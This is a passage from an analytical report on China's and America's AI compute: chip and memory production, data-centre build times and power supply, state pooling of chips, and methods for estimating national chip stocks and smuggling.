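The government invests mainly through a national chip fund known as the Big Fund. Its third phase, registered in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), according to *Intelligence Portal*, an anonymous website that cites Reuters. That is less than TSMC plans to invest in 2026 alone, although the fund is only one source of money. Local governments also invest, and CXMT planned to raise capital on Shanghai's stock market for technology companies, as SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT is Set to Challenge DRAM* notes.

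Purchasing rules provide a second source of finance. Chinese companies need official approval to import even the Nvidia chips that the US allows them to buy. In a June 2026 survey of 60 Chinese technology executives, firms planned to raise the local share of their AI chip budgets from 30% to 46% within a year. SMIC is the only Chinese manufacturer that makes 7-nanometre-class logic in volume, so designers who cannot use TSMC have to accept SMIC's prices. In February, SMIC warned that the cost of new equipment would reduce its 2026 profitability, but by the second quarter it had raised prices and its profit margin had increased.

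McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. That explanation is now less convincing because Beijing still required import approvals after Washington agreed to sell the far more powerful H200. Protecting demand for Chinese chips now seems at least as likely a motive, even though it leaves Chinese AI companies with less compute in the short run.

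About fifteen designers are competing for SMIC's scarce advanced capacity, and MForum.ru predicts that the state will decide who gets it, with Huawei as the largest customer. Concentrating wafers on one designer could help SMIC improve its yield faster, because it would make more copies of the same chip. But it would slow companies such as Cambricon, which aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026. SMIC has also given Chinese customers more of its capacity, and they accounted for 90.8% of its third-quarter revenue, according to the Global Times article *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026).

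The Communist Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023 to direct such efforts. Its head, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, also leads a group that approves chip-industry mergers and distributes research money. CSIS argues that combining these roles lets officials quickly turn technical advances into investment. Companies also share engineers and expertise. Huawei works with SMIC on manufacturing processes, and it sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips. Even with their help, DeepSeek could not complete a training run, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

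Huawei is also building its own fabs. The Decoder reported in 2025 that these might match SMIC's capacity by 2026, but in August 2026 Tom's Hardware still described SMIC as the only domestic source of logic for Ascend chips.

### Domestic toolmaking and lithography

China's expansion so far has relied heavily on foreign chipmaking tools. SMIC and CXMT have received tens of billions of dollars' worth of them, according to SemiAnalysis, and still import chemicals that only foreign suppliers make. How long the expansion can continue under tighter controls depends on China's own toolmakers.

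China is furthest behind in lithography and has no EUV machine in production. CSIS describes a Huawei effort to create EUV light by firing lasers at droplets of tin, as ASML's machines do. A prototype was reportedly in testing, with 5-nanometre production planned for 2026 and volume manufacturing for 2027. Press reports in December 2025 described a machine in Shenzhen, built with the help of former ASML engineers, that could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip. The reports also said Huawei was coordinating thousands of engineers from companies and state institutes.

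The original schedule now looks unrealistic. In 2026 SMIC's best process still used DUV machines, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines before 2030. It predicts that SMIC's next process will be only about 20% denser than the current one. The project seems to have ample money and staff, but it faces years of delay because an EUV machine needs extremely precise mirrors, a stable light source, and long testing in a factory.

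China is better placed in packaging. Huawei plans to stack logic dies, which adds transistors without making them smaller. Much of the equipment for this is outside American export controls. The Dutch company Besi, which makes machines for bonding stacked dies, earned 45% of its revenue from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. The Chinese toolmaker Naura presented a competing machine in March 2026.

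But stacking makes poor yields worse, since a two-layer chip needs two good dies. Epoch AI calculates that if small phone dies have a 70% yield, about half of the stacks made from them would work, but only about 1% would work with 800-square-millimetre dies at the same defect density. Huawei is therefore starting with phones and does not plan a stacked Ascend chip until 2030.

### How fast output could grow by 2030

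SemiAnalysis made the strongest technical case for rapid growth in 2025. It calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them, and that better yields would greatly increase output. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to meet 86% of the country's demand for AI chips by 2030, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*. TrendForce expects almost 90% as early as 2026, which seems high because IDC estimated that Nvidia still had 34% of the market in the first half. Chinese suppliers could also gain market share because imports fall, even if their own output does not grow.

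Chinese state media are even more optimistic. In a September 2026 article in Global Times, the telecommunications analyst Xiang Ligang called the industry's momentum "unstoppable". The newspaper also reported that Huawei had brought forward its next AI chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. A faster chip would provide more compute per unit of scarce memory, but releasing it earlier does not give Huawei more wafers or HBM. In the same article, the economist Liu Gang acknowledged that China still lags in advanced manufacturing, and a later Global Times report listed memory, packaging and factory capacity as constraints.

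McGuire, Epoch AI and the research firm Rhodium Group (in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*) all expect export controls to keep China well behind the United States in computing power. McGuire underestimated how many chips Huawei would make in 2025, but his conclusion holds up because Nvidia's lead is so large. Even on his aggressive assumptions, Huawei would produce only 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, which is close to Epoch AI's later estimate.

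China's chip output could grow very fast and still be small compared with Nvidia's. Using only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, little more than its total from all sources in 2026. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million, or 14 to 20 times as much as in 2026. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

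Nearly all of that growth would come after 2028, as new memory plants filled up and Huawei introduced faster chips. The scenario assumes that China can process two million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, compared with 1.4 million in some other estimates. If HBM took the same share of 1.4 million wafers, Huawei's output would be about 8 to 13 million H100-equivalents. The case for slow growth is therefore stronger until 2028, while Huawei still depends on memory plants that are only starting to make HBM. After that, the outcome depends more on whether China can buy or build enough machines. Extending the 2026 to 2028 trend could miss most of the increase.

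## How fast data-centre capacity can grow

AI chips need a building with enough power and cooling before they can be used. Such a building can be finished much faster than a chip fab, and builders can speed up the work by adding shifts, since construction crews don't normally work at night. The fastest large site on record had 100,000 chips running about four months after work began. Most take longer. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation, based on Epoch AI's records.

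### Building times at four sites

The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, *Colossus 2*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI uses satellite photographs, permits and company statements to date construction. The two Colossus sites are in Memphis, Tennessee, and belong to Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI. Abilene is in Texas and Horinger is in Inner Mongolia. Megawatt figures are for IT power, which is the power available to the servers, excluding cooling. Chip counts are in H100-equivalents.

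| Site | Work began | First operation | Size at first operation | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | August 2024 (under 4 months) | 35 MW, 25,000 | 340 MW, 276,000 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 (8 months) | 239 MW, 278,000 | 946 MW, 1.11 million |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 (16 months) | 103 MW, 127,000 | 824 MW, 1.02 million |
| Huawei Horinger | October 2023 | June 2025 (20 months) | 42 MW, 19,000 | 170 MW, 81,000 |

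Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power partly from the cooling equipment it can see. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, these estimates could be off by up to a factor of two, but they were within a factor of 1.5 wherever Epoch AI could check them. Its latest estimate of Abilene's size includes two buildings that it only assumes were running by November 2026.

xAI says in *Our gigafactory* that others told it Colossus 1 would take 24 months and that it finished in four. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) of SemiAnalysis give 122 days and describe the cluster as built from scratch. Epoch AI's dates give 131 days to the first 100,000 H100s, which roughly supports the claimed speed. But xAI fitted out an empty Electrolux factory rather than starting from scratch. It also says that it doubled the cluster in another 92 days, whereas Epoch AI first records 200,000 chips after 168.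 Some companies call a site operational when it starts drawing power and others when the chips start running, so differences of a few months are common.

Early reports about Colossus 2 were also too optimistic. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cited a SemiAnalysis finding that the site had 200 megawatts running six months after xAI bought the warehouse in March 2025, and could reach a gigawatt about three months later. A satellite photograph from early September 2025 showed enough cooling for 200 megawatts, but the gas turbines were not yet fully connected. The first 110,000 chips were running in October. The site did not reach 946 megawatts, with about 440,000 chips, until June 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still lists 946 megawatts for November, but another Epoch AI page lists 1,246 megawatts.

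Abilene is a better guide to building on empty land. The first building, with about 50,000 chips, took 16 months. Crews had started on the other buildings before it was finished, so the campus then added roughly 55 megawatts a month. Colossus 2 added about 90 megawatts a month after its first chips came online, and Horinger added about nine.

A shortage of chips probably slowed Horinger's growth more than construction did. One of its buildings was structurally complete in February 2025 except for some cooling towers, yet Epoch AI did not consider it operational until May 2026. A shortage of Ascend chips would explain the delay, though satellite images show only that the cooling equipment arrived late. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that also depends on Huawei's output. That minimum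 is half of the roughly 320,000 Ascend 950DT chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for compute has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### The steps, and which of them a state can shorten

Several jobs go on side by side at a data-centre site, so their times don't simply add up:

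Time to first operation = longest of (building, power supply, chip delivery) + installation

Suppose work on a building, a grid connection and a chip order starts at the same time. The building takes ten months, the grid connection 24 and the chips six. Installation then takes three months, so the site opens after 27. Using extra shifts to finish the building in six months would save no time, because the grid connection would still take 24. If the owner instead rents generators that arrive in month six, the site opens after 13 months. Extra shifts would then help, since finishing the building in six months would bring the opening forward to month nine.

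**Site and permits.** This is the easiest step for a government to shorten, because the government causes much of the delay. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and the Energy Department offered some of its land. Federal orders do not remove local opposition, however. Epoch AI notes that Lordstown, Ohio, the site of another Stargate project, has banned future data centres. In Horinger, clearing began in three zones at once after an official ceremony.

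**Power supply.** A grid connection needs a substation, whose transformers reduce the high voltage of long-distance lines. In 2025 American buyers typically waited more than two years for a large transformer, and makers of large gas turbines were taking orders for delivery around the end of the decade. As with chipmaking machines, giving one site priority delays other customers unless the manufacturers expand, which takes years. Transformer factories could increase output sooner by adding shifts, because workers do much of the winding and assembly by hand, but they would need trained people and enough of the special steel used in the cores.

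The fastest builders have avoided the queues. At Abilene, the first two buildings used a substation from 2022, and the campus added ten gas turbines. The developers at Lordstown can probably use a Foxconn factory's substation. Colossus 1 ran partly on gas turbines while xAI waited for substations. The county issued a permit for turbines only in July 2025, almost a year after the first chips started running. For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly for faster approval. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* puts the gas plant supplying the xAI sites at 1.2 gigawatts.

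Disused factories with large power connections are therefore potential AI capacity, and a government could list them in advance. Rental equipment is also potential capacity, though there is much less of it. Musk has said that xAI rented about a quarter of all the mobile cooling capacity in the United States for Colossus 1. A state could not rent that much for each of ten sites at once.

**Cooling.** Chillers and cooling towers are simpler to make than turbines, but a site cannot run more chips than it can cool. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute running at Colossus 1 fell by about a quarter in September 2025, when xAI removed some chillers before the replacement system was ready. The estimate recovered within two months.

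**Labour and installation.** Electricians are the scarcest workers on many American sites, and an apprenticeship lasts four to five years. A government could transfer electricians from other projects within weeks, as governments did with factory workers in the 1940s, but housing or industry would lose them. It could also pay for night work. Musk said that crews at Colossus 1 laid network cables in four shifts around the clock. Where it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network take 150 days from the completion of a roof to first operation. Much of this work is manual, so extra crews should speed it up, although tests and inspections have to be done in order.

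### Electricity in the United States and China

China builds power stations far faster than the United States does. It added more than 500 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration, while the US Energy Information Administration counted about 53 gigawatts of new large-scale American capacity. This ratio of roughly ten to one exaggerates the difference in usable electricity, because most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, whose average output is far below their rated maximum, and the American total includes batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. China's electricity use rose by about 500 terawatt-hours that year, equivalent to a constant 57 gigawatts. American generation rose by roughly 120 terawatt-hours, or 14 gigawatts, though it might have risen further if demand had been higher.

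AI needs a much larger share of the increase in American electricity generation. Colossus 2 has about 0.85 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 would need about 20 gigawatts for the servers. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%. If three-quarters of the chips went to American sites, those sites would need 18 to 22 gigawatts of capacity. Data centres typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity, so the sites would use 11 to 18 gigawatts, about as much as the whole rise in American generation in 2025.

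Horinger needs 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent because Huawei's chips are less efficient. But Huawei's expected output of 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 would need less than three gigawatts, under 5% of the yearly growth in China's electricity use. Imported chips would add to this, but China can still power many more chips than it can currently make or buy. Rhodium Group likewise puts China ahead in energy, and the G7 countries and their partners ahead in chips.

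This advantage will matter more if China's chip output grows as quickly after 2028 as the optimistic forecasts suggest. Egan (2025) warns in *Global Compute and National Security* that countries with spare energy, capital and flexible rules could overtake the United States in compute. China has the energy but still lacks the chips. In the United States, power was the main constraint until 2026, when chips overtook it.

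Texas, which has more of the large AI sites tracked by Epoch AI than any other state, paused grid approvals in August 2026. Such a pause presumably spares sites that already have a connection, but it delays new ones and encourages companies to build their own gas plants. The federal Energy Department, by contrast, has used emergency orders since 2025 to keep old power stations open after their planned closing dates. Each order preserves hundreds of megawatts within days, far faster than a replacement could be built. A government could also ration electricity. Cutting off another large user on the same part of the grid as a data centre would free power just as quickly.

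At an April 2026 meeting, China's top leadership called for more planning and construction of computing infrastructure and power grids, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. In August, the energy company Envision opened a campus at Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with a planned capacity of two gigawatts. It is unclear how much of that capacity was running at the opening.

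### East Data West Compute and the 2030 target

China's main programme for locating data centres is East Data West Compute, launched in 2022. It moves computing work from the crowded eastern provinces to the west, where land and electricity are cheaper. The programme has eight national hubs and ten data-centre clusters, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*. Distance matters little for training a model or storing records, but services that must respond within a few milliseconds have to stay near their users.

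China's government sets its computing targets in exaFLOPS, each equal to 10^18 operations a second. In its 2023 *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) called for more than 300 exaFLOPS by 2025. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) gives the same total for East Data West Compute, measured in 32-bit operations.

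In September 2026 the ministry set a target of 9,800 exaFLOPS of "intelligent" (AI) computing by 2030. The Henan government's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026) confirms the figure. The new target cannot be compared directly with the older one because they count different operations. Official capacity was 1,590 exaFLOPS at the end of 2025, so reaching the target would take a sixfold increase in five years, or about 44% a year.

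Actual growth has been much faster. Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* reports that China had 2,592 exaFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. From that level, it needs to grow only about 37% a year to reach the target. Because the official forecast assumes such a slowdown, outside observers can infer little from it about how fast the state could expand in an emergency. IDC, which counts somewhat differently, expects a slightly higher total of 10,524 exaFLOPS in 2030.

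The ministry expects investment in information infrastructure of 3.8 trillion yuan over the five years, barely more than the 3.7 trillion of the previous five. It may be relying on cheaper chips, or on private spending outside that total. The plan also calls for clusters of 100,000 chips or more. State television reported that the first such cluster made entirely from Chinese chips began operating in Zhengzhou in August, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

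Much of the capacity China built in the first years of the programme stood idle. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many data centres were running at only 20 to 30% of capacity. After ChatGPT appeared, local governments and inexperienced investors had bought chips without securing customers, often for sites with slow connections to the cities. ServerNews was still reporting idle sites in autumn 2026. Analysts in CNA's *China is betting on bigger tech hubs for growth* warn that construction could again outpace demand.

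China probably has less idle capacity now than in 2025. It had 602 million users of generative AI at the end of that year, up 142% in twelve months, and servers fill about 76% of the racks in the Horinger area. The remaining racks are of limited use while chips are scarce, because an empty rack with power saves a builder months but provides no compute until chips arrive. Idle chips can provide compute immediately, so reports that don't distinguish them from empty racks make China's reserve hard to estimate.

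### More compute without new buildings

The quickest way to expand is to use installed chips more fully or for something else. The useful compute that a project gets from a stock of chips is:

Useful compute = installed compute × share of chips assigned × share of time they run × share of peak speed achieved

The last term, utilisation, is low even in well-run clusters. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on up to 16,384 H100s, the chips achieved 38 to 43% of their peak speed. Processors wait for data and for one another, and Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days. Raising utilisation from 40% to 50% would increase useful compute by a quarter, but it would take skilled engineers months of work on the software, and a government could not achieve it by decree.

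The other terms can change faster. DeepSeek published a day of operating data in early 2025. Its service used 278 servers at peak and 227 on average, and the company switched some servers to research at night. A state that ordered every company to do the same would gain perhaps a fifth of the chips that serve customers.

Sharing chips between rarely used models can save more. In a trial by the Chinese company Alibaba, this cut the number of Nvidia chips needed for several dozen models from 1,192 to 213. That result applies only to the least busy part of a cloud service, where each model previously had its own chips, which sat idle between occasional requests.

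A state could also stop serving customers altogether and use the chips for training. The potential gain is growing as a larger share of compute goes to running finished models. Interfax reports that Liu Wenqiang, of a Chinese government research centre, expects running models to account for 85% of AI computing in China by 2030. If the other 15% went to training, a complete switch would raise training compute almost sevenfold. But it would also shut down services that hospitals, companies and government offices may depend on. Chips with slower memory, such as Huawei's 950PR, would be poor at training.

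### Pooling and requisition

The largest gain would come from giving one project everyone else's chips. If the leading company holds a share s of national compute, pooling all of it multiplies that company's compute by 1/s. In a country with a million H100-equivalents, a company with 20% would go from 200,000 to a million, a fivefold increase, without any new chips or buildings. If the national stock were tripling every year, the company would otherwise need almost 18 months to grow that much.

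American law gives the government some power to do this. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of others, and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Such an order could give a government project priority access to a cloud company's chips, or move a data centre up the queue for transformers. Congress let the Act's power to seize property outright expire in 1953. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not take over the steel mills without authority from Congress. No court has decided whether the remaining powers would let the government claim most of a company's computing capacity for months.

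In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs and computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such reports would give a government much of the information it needs to pool chips quickly.

China's powers are broader. Once the state declares a mobilisation, the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 obliges organisations and individuals to hand over civilian resources, with compensation afterwards. The government may not need the law, because it controls the big telecommunications companies, which run many of the data centres, and private firms need its approval for much of their business.

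China is also building the technical means to share computing in peacetime. A ministry plan for connecting computing resources called for a common platform linking the public computing services of leading companies by 2026, and for standard connections across the country by 2028. Progress so far is modest. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that the national platform monitors 1,129 facilities and can schedule 110 exaFLOPS. That is about 7% of the official total for AI computing at the end of 2025.

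A government with legal authority over a data centre would still need the cooperation of the engineers who run it to use it for a new project, because they know its faults and its software. In both countries, the government would also need time to move data and install programs. The first chips could start new work within days, but organising a large and varied pool would probably take weeks or months.

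### Joining distant sites

Chips pooled across sites are easiest to use for work that divides into separate tasks. One site can answer users' questions or test a small model without communicating with the others. Training one large model is harder, because the sites must regularly combine their updates to the model.

In the simplest method, each site works on different data and then sends the others its proposed change to every number in the model. The time this takes is roughly:

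Exchange time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ link speed

China wants to install links of 400 and 800 gigabits a second more widely between its national hubs, according to Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure*. Sending a model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, would take 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit link and 20 seconds over an 800-gigabit link. One training step in a large cluster often takes less than ten seconds, so if the full model had to be sent between hubs at every step, the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

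Adding parallel network links between data centres shortens the wait for data to move between them. Google used several data centres to train its Gemini Ultra model in 2023, but it had designed the network and chips to work together. A state that joined sites at short notice would have to start with existing fibre. Its chips would also differ in speed and software, and a tightly coupled training run can go only as fast as its slowest chips.

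Sites can also communicate less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains alone for about 500 steps before the sites combine their results. A 20-second exchange then adds little to the total training time. Most published tests of such methods have used models much smaller than the leading ones, so the loss at full scale is uncertain.

China may have made more progress than this suggests. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by an American infrastructure company, repeats a claim that a network across 40 Chinese cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That figure is plausible for separate tasks or for methods like DiLoCo, but it would be surprising for ordinary training of one large model. A signal takes about ten milliseconds to cross 2,000 kilometres of fibre, thousands of times longer than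 it takes to travel between neighbouring servers.

The fivefold gain from pooling shrinks once these losses are included:

Gain = 1 + (1 − s) ÷ s × share of other chips taken × their relative efficiency

Suppose the leading company has 20% of national compute and the state gives it the use of other companies' chips, except for the 30% that keep running essential services. If the transferred chips work at 70% of the efficiency they would have at the leading company's own site, its effective compute rises to 1 + 4 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about three times its original level. In a country whose stock of compute triples every year, this equals a year's growth within weeks or months, though the state can make the gain only once.

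## How national stocks of AI chips are estimated

CSET proposed common standards for how organisations record their own compute use, so that managers could budget it and regulators could oversee AI. It wanted standards bodies such as NIST and ISO to develop the standards with large companies. If every cloud provider reported usage in the same format, a customer of three providers could easily add up its total. CSET also hoped the records would help researchers estimate energy use and help companies decide which models need extra safety tests.

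### A developer's use and a country's chips

A developer's records measure work done over a period:

Operations used = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

A national estimate measures a country's stock of AI chips, regardless of how they are used. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would need about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, while a million would need seven hours.

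An estimate of a country's AI chip stock has to specify whether it covers the chips in the country, those its companies own or those they use. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). Some of those chips may also be abroad. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) describes how a customer in Shenzhen can legally use Nvidia chips in Malaysia, because American controls restrict where a chip goes rather than who uses it. Adding up every developer's records would miscount the national stock, because the total would include chips rented abroad and leave out idle ones.

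ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* separates these categories for China, mostly with data up to the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

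The total is about 2.8 million, including 1.8 million in China. The figure for rented chips depends on a few large clusters in Southeast Asia and a guess about how many others exist. The four big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese customers. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) also attributes almost half of China's compute to smuggled and rented chips.

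A companion ChinaTalk article estimated the compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and reached nearly the same total. The agreement is only weak evidence that the total is right, because the article claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

### Company sales and shipments

For companies that publish their revenue, analysts can estimate the number of chips sold:

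Chips sold = revenue from AI chips × share of that revenue from one model ÷ average price of that model

AMD's data-centre business had revenue of $3.86 billion in the last quarter of 2024. You et al. attribute about $1.8 billion of this to AI chips. If AMD had sold only its main model, which cost $10,000 to $15,000 at the time, it would have sold 120,000 to 180,000 chips. The largest errors come from the price and the mix of models, because AMD rarely publishes either and big customers negotiate discounts.

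Huawei does not publish enough data for this method, so You and colleagues combine other analysts' estimates. They put Huawei's 2025 sales at 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. The range seems too narrow, because the brokerage Bernstein estimated 350,000 chips of each of Huawei's two main models, which would be about 390,000 H100-equivalents and so below that range.

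Legal imports are the best-documented part of China's stock, but how much capacity they add depends on how the chips are used. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which ChinaTalk counts as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. That conversion ignores the H20's fast memory, which ChinaTalk notes arguably makes it better than an H100 at running finished models. These purchases therefore added little to China's capacity for training models but a great deal to its capacity for serving users.

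### Wafer and memory supply

Analysts can also estimate chip production from wafers, yield, packaging and memory. This helps when a chip designer hides its sales, and it can reveal growth before the chips exist. An estimate based on wafers alone can be far too high, as it would be for Huawei, which is short of high-bandwidth memory.

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a method that tracks each component separately and assigns it to the quarter in which manufacturers used it, not the quarter in which the finished chip was sold. An analyst who used the sale date would compare one quarter's memory supply with chips whose memory came from an earlier quarter.

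The method can miss a large share of a country's chips if they contain imported parts. For example, a count of wafers from Chinese fabs would not include the dies that TSMC made for Huawei.

Amazon's Trainium2 chip offers a rough test of the method. Early in 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that 1.1 to 1.4 million of the chips would be produced that year. If the later estimate by You et al. of about two million is right, the forecast was 30 to 45% too low. That estimate is also uncertain, because it combines good evidence for about 1.3 million chips at two campuses with an assumption that these were roughly half of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed.

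### Power draw and satellite images

A data centre's power supply limits how many chips it can run:

H100-equivalents = power available to the servers ÷ power per H100-equivalent

Huawei's Horinger campus has an estimated 170 megawatts of power, which at 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent supports about 81,000 H100-equivalents. With the more efficient chips of xAI's Colossus 2, the same power would support 200,000. An analyst who mistook the type of chip could therefore be wrong by a factor of about 2.5, on top of any error in the power estimate.

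Epoch AI uses signs such as moving fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and parked cars to judge whether a building at Horinger is running. These signs don't show how many racks are full, so it applies the 76% occupancy reported for the whole district to each building. The signs also don't show what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Ansari found no published study of how often a test based on power use would raise a false alarm.

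Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem for national totals. Horinger has less than 5% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates is inside China, and analysts have to find every other site too. The Federal Reserve (2026) therefore treats data on known Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

### Official totals in exaFLOPS

In April 2026 China's industry ministry reported 1,882 exaFLOPS of AI computing power. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) found that this was more than 6,000 times the total for China's machines on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. It also reported that some experts suspected a "dark pool" of computing power.

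Most of that ratio arises because the Top500 ranks machines by 64-bit arithmetic, while the ministry counts the simpler operations used in AI. The Star estimates that the ministry's total would be 120 to 230 exaFLOPS by the Top500's standard, which lowers the ratio to between roughly 400 and 700. That conversion is doubtful because some AI chips are very slow at 64-bit arithmetic. The H20, for example, is rated at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second but only about one trillion 64-bit operations.

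The two totals also cover different machines. The Top500 includes only supercomputers whose owners submit results, and its co-founder Jack Dongarra says China stopped submitting its most advanced ones. The list also omits most commercial AI data centres in both China and the United States. The comparison is not evidence of a secret stock, because the ministry published its total.

Converting the official figure to H100-equivalents gives a better test. For the 1,590 exaFLOPS that China reported for the end of 2025, the result depends on the number format:

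| Operations counted | H100's peak, trillion a second | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,980 | 800,000 |
| 16-bit | 990 | 1.6 million |
| Standard 32-bit | 67 | 24 million |

The 32-bit result is impossible because chip designers had sold only about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by then. The 16-bit result is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China. The official total therefore probably counts 16-bit operations, and a vast hidden stock is unlikely. The two figures could be close partly by coincidence, since the official total may include weak processors and omit smuggled ones.

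CSIS quotes China's older target of 300 exaFLOPS without a number format, so that figure is just as ambiguous. The target equals about 4.5 million H100s at their standard 32-bit speed but only about 150,000 at their 8-bit speed.

### Customs and court records

Customs data record the value of goods but rarely the model of chip. They also miss chips that enter a country inside other products. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) estimates that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips, yet it reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, or 3% of the world total. Many of the missing chips presumably arrived in phones, computers and servers.

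Analysts look at trade in servers to estimate how many AI chips each country has. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself.

Customs data can also point to smuggling when two countries' records disagree. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. China may have recorded more because importers there have less to hide, since China does not outlaw the sale of chips that the United States restricts. If the whole gap consisted of servers like those in the largest criminal case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents.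 But some of the servers may have been ordinary ones, and trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

Tracing individual shipments gives firmer evidence but finds far less. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, less than 1% of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS says this is almost certainly an underestimate because it counted only chips explicitly named in documents. Some entries also lacked weights or freight costs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

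### The smuggling estimate

The fullest estimate of smuggling combines court cases with reporting on China's grey market. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It puts legal imports and domestic production at about 1.2 million, so under the median estimate, smuggled chips make up roughly a third of the chips in China. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

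Epoch AI estimates in two ways how many AI chips have been diverted towards China. The first adds up public allegations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of this. In one, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

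Neither case shows exactly how many chips reached China. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against confusing the front company's $2.5 billion of purchases with the roughly $510 million of servers that prosecutors specifically say went to China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers did, because prosecutors describe most of them as diverted. For Megaspeed, it allows anything from none to all of the missing 50,000 chips. It then calculates, in simplified form:

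Smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China × accuracy of reports ÷ share of smuggling detected

Using the midpoint of each range for the two big cases gives an estimate of about 190,000 H100-equivalents reaching China. Multiplying this by Epoch AI's typical accuracy of 80% gives about 153,000. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000, close to the full model's median of 530,000.

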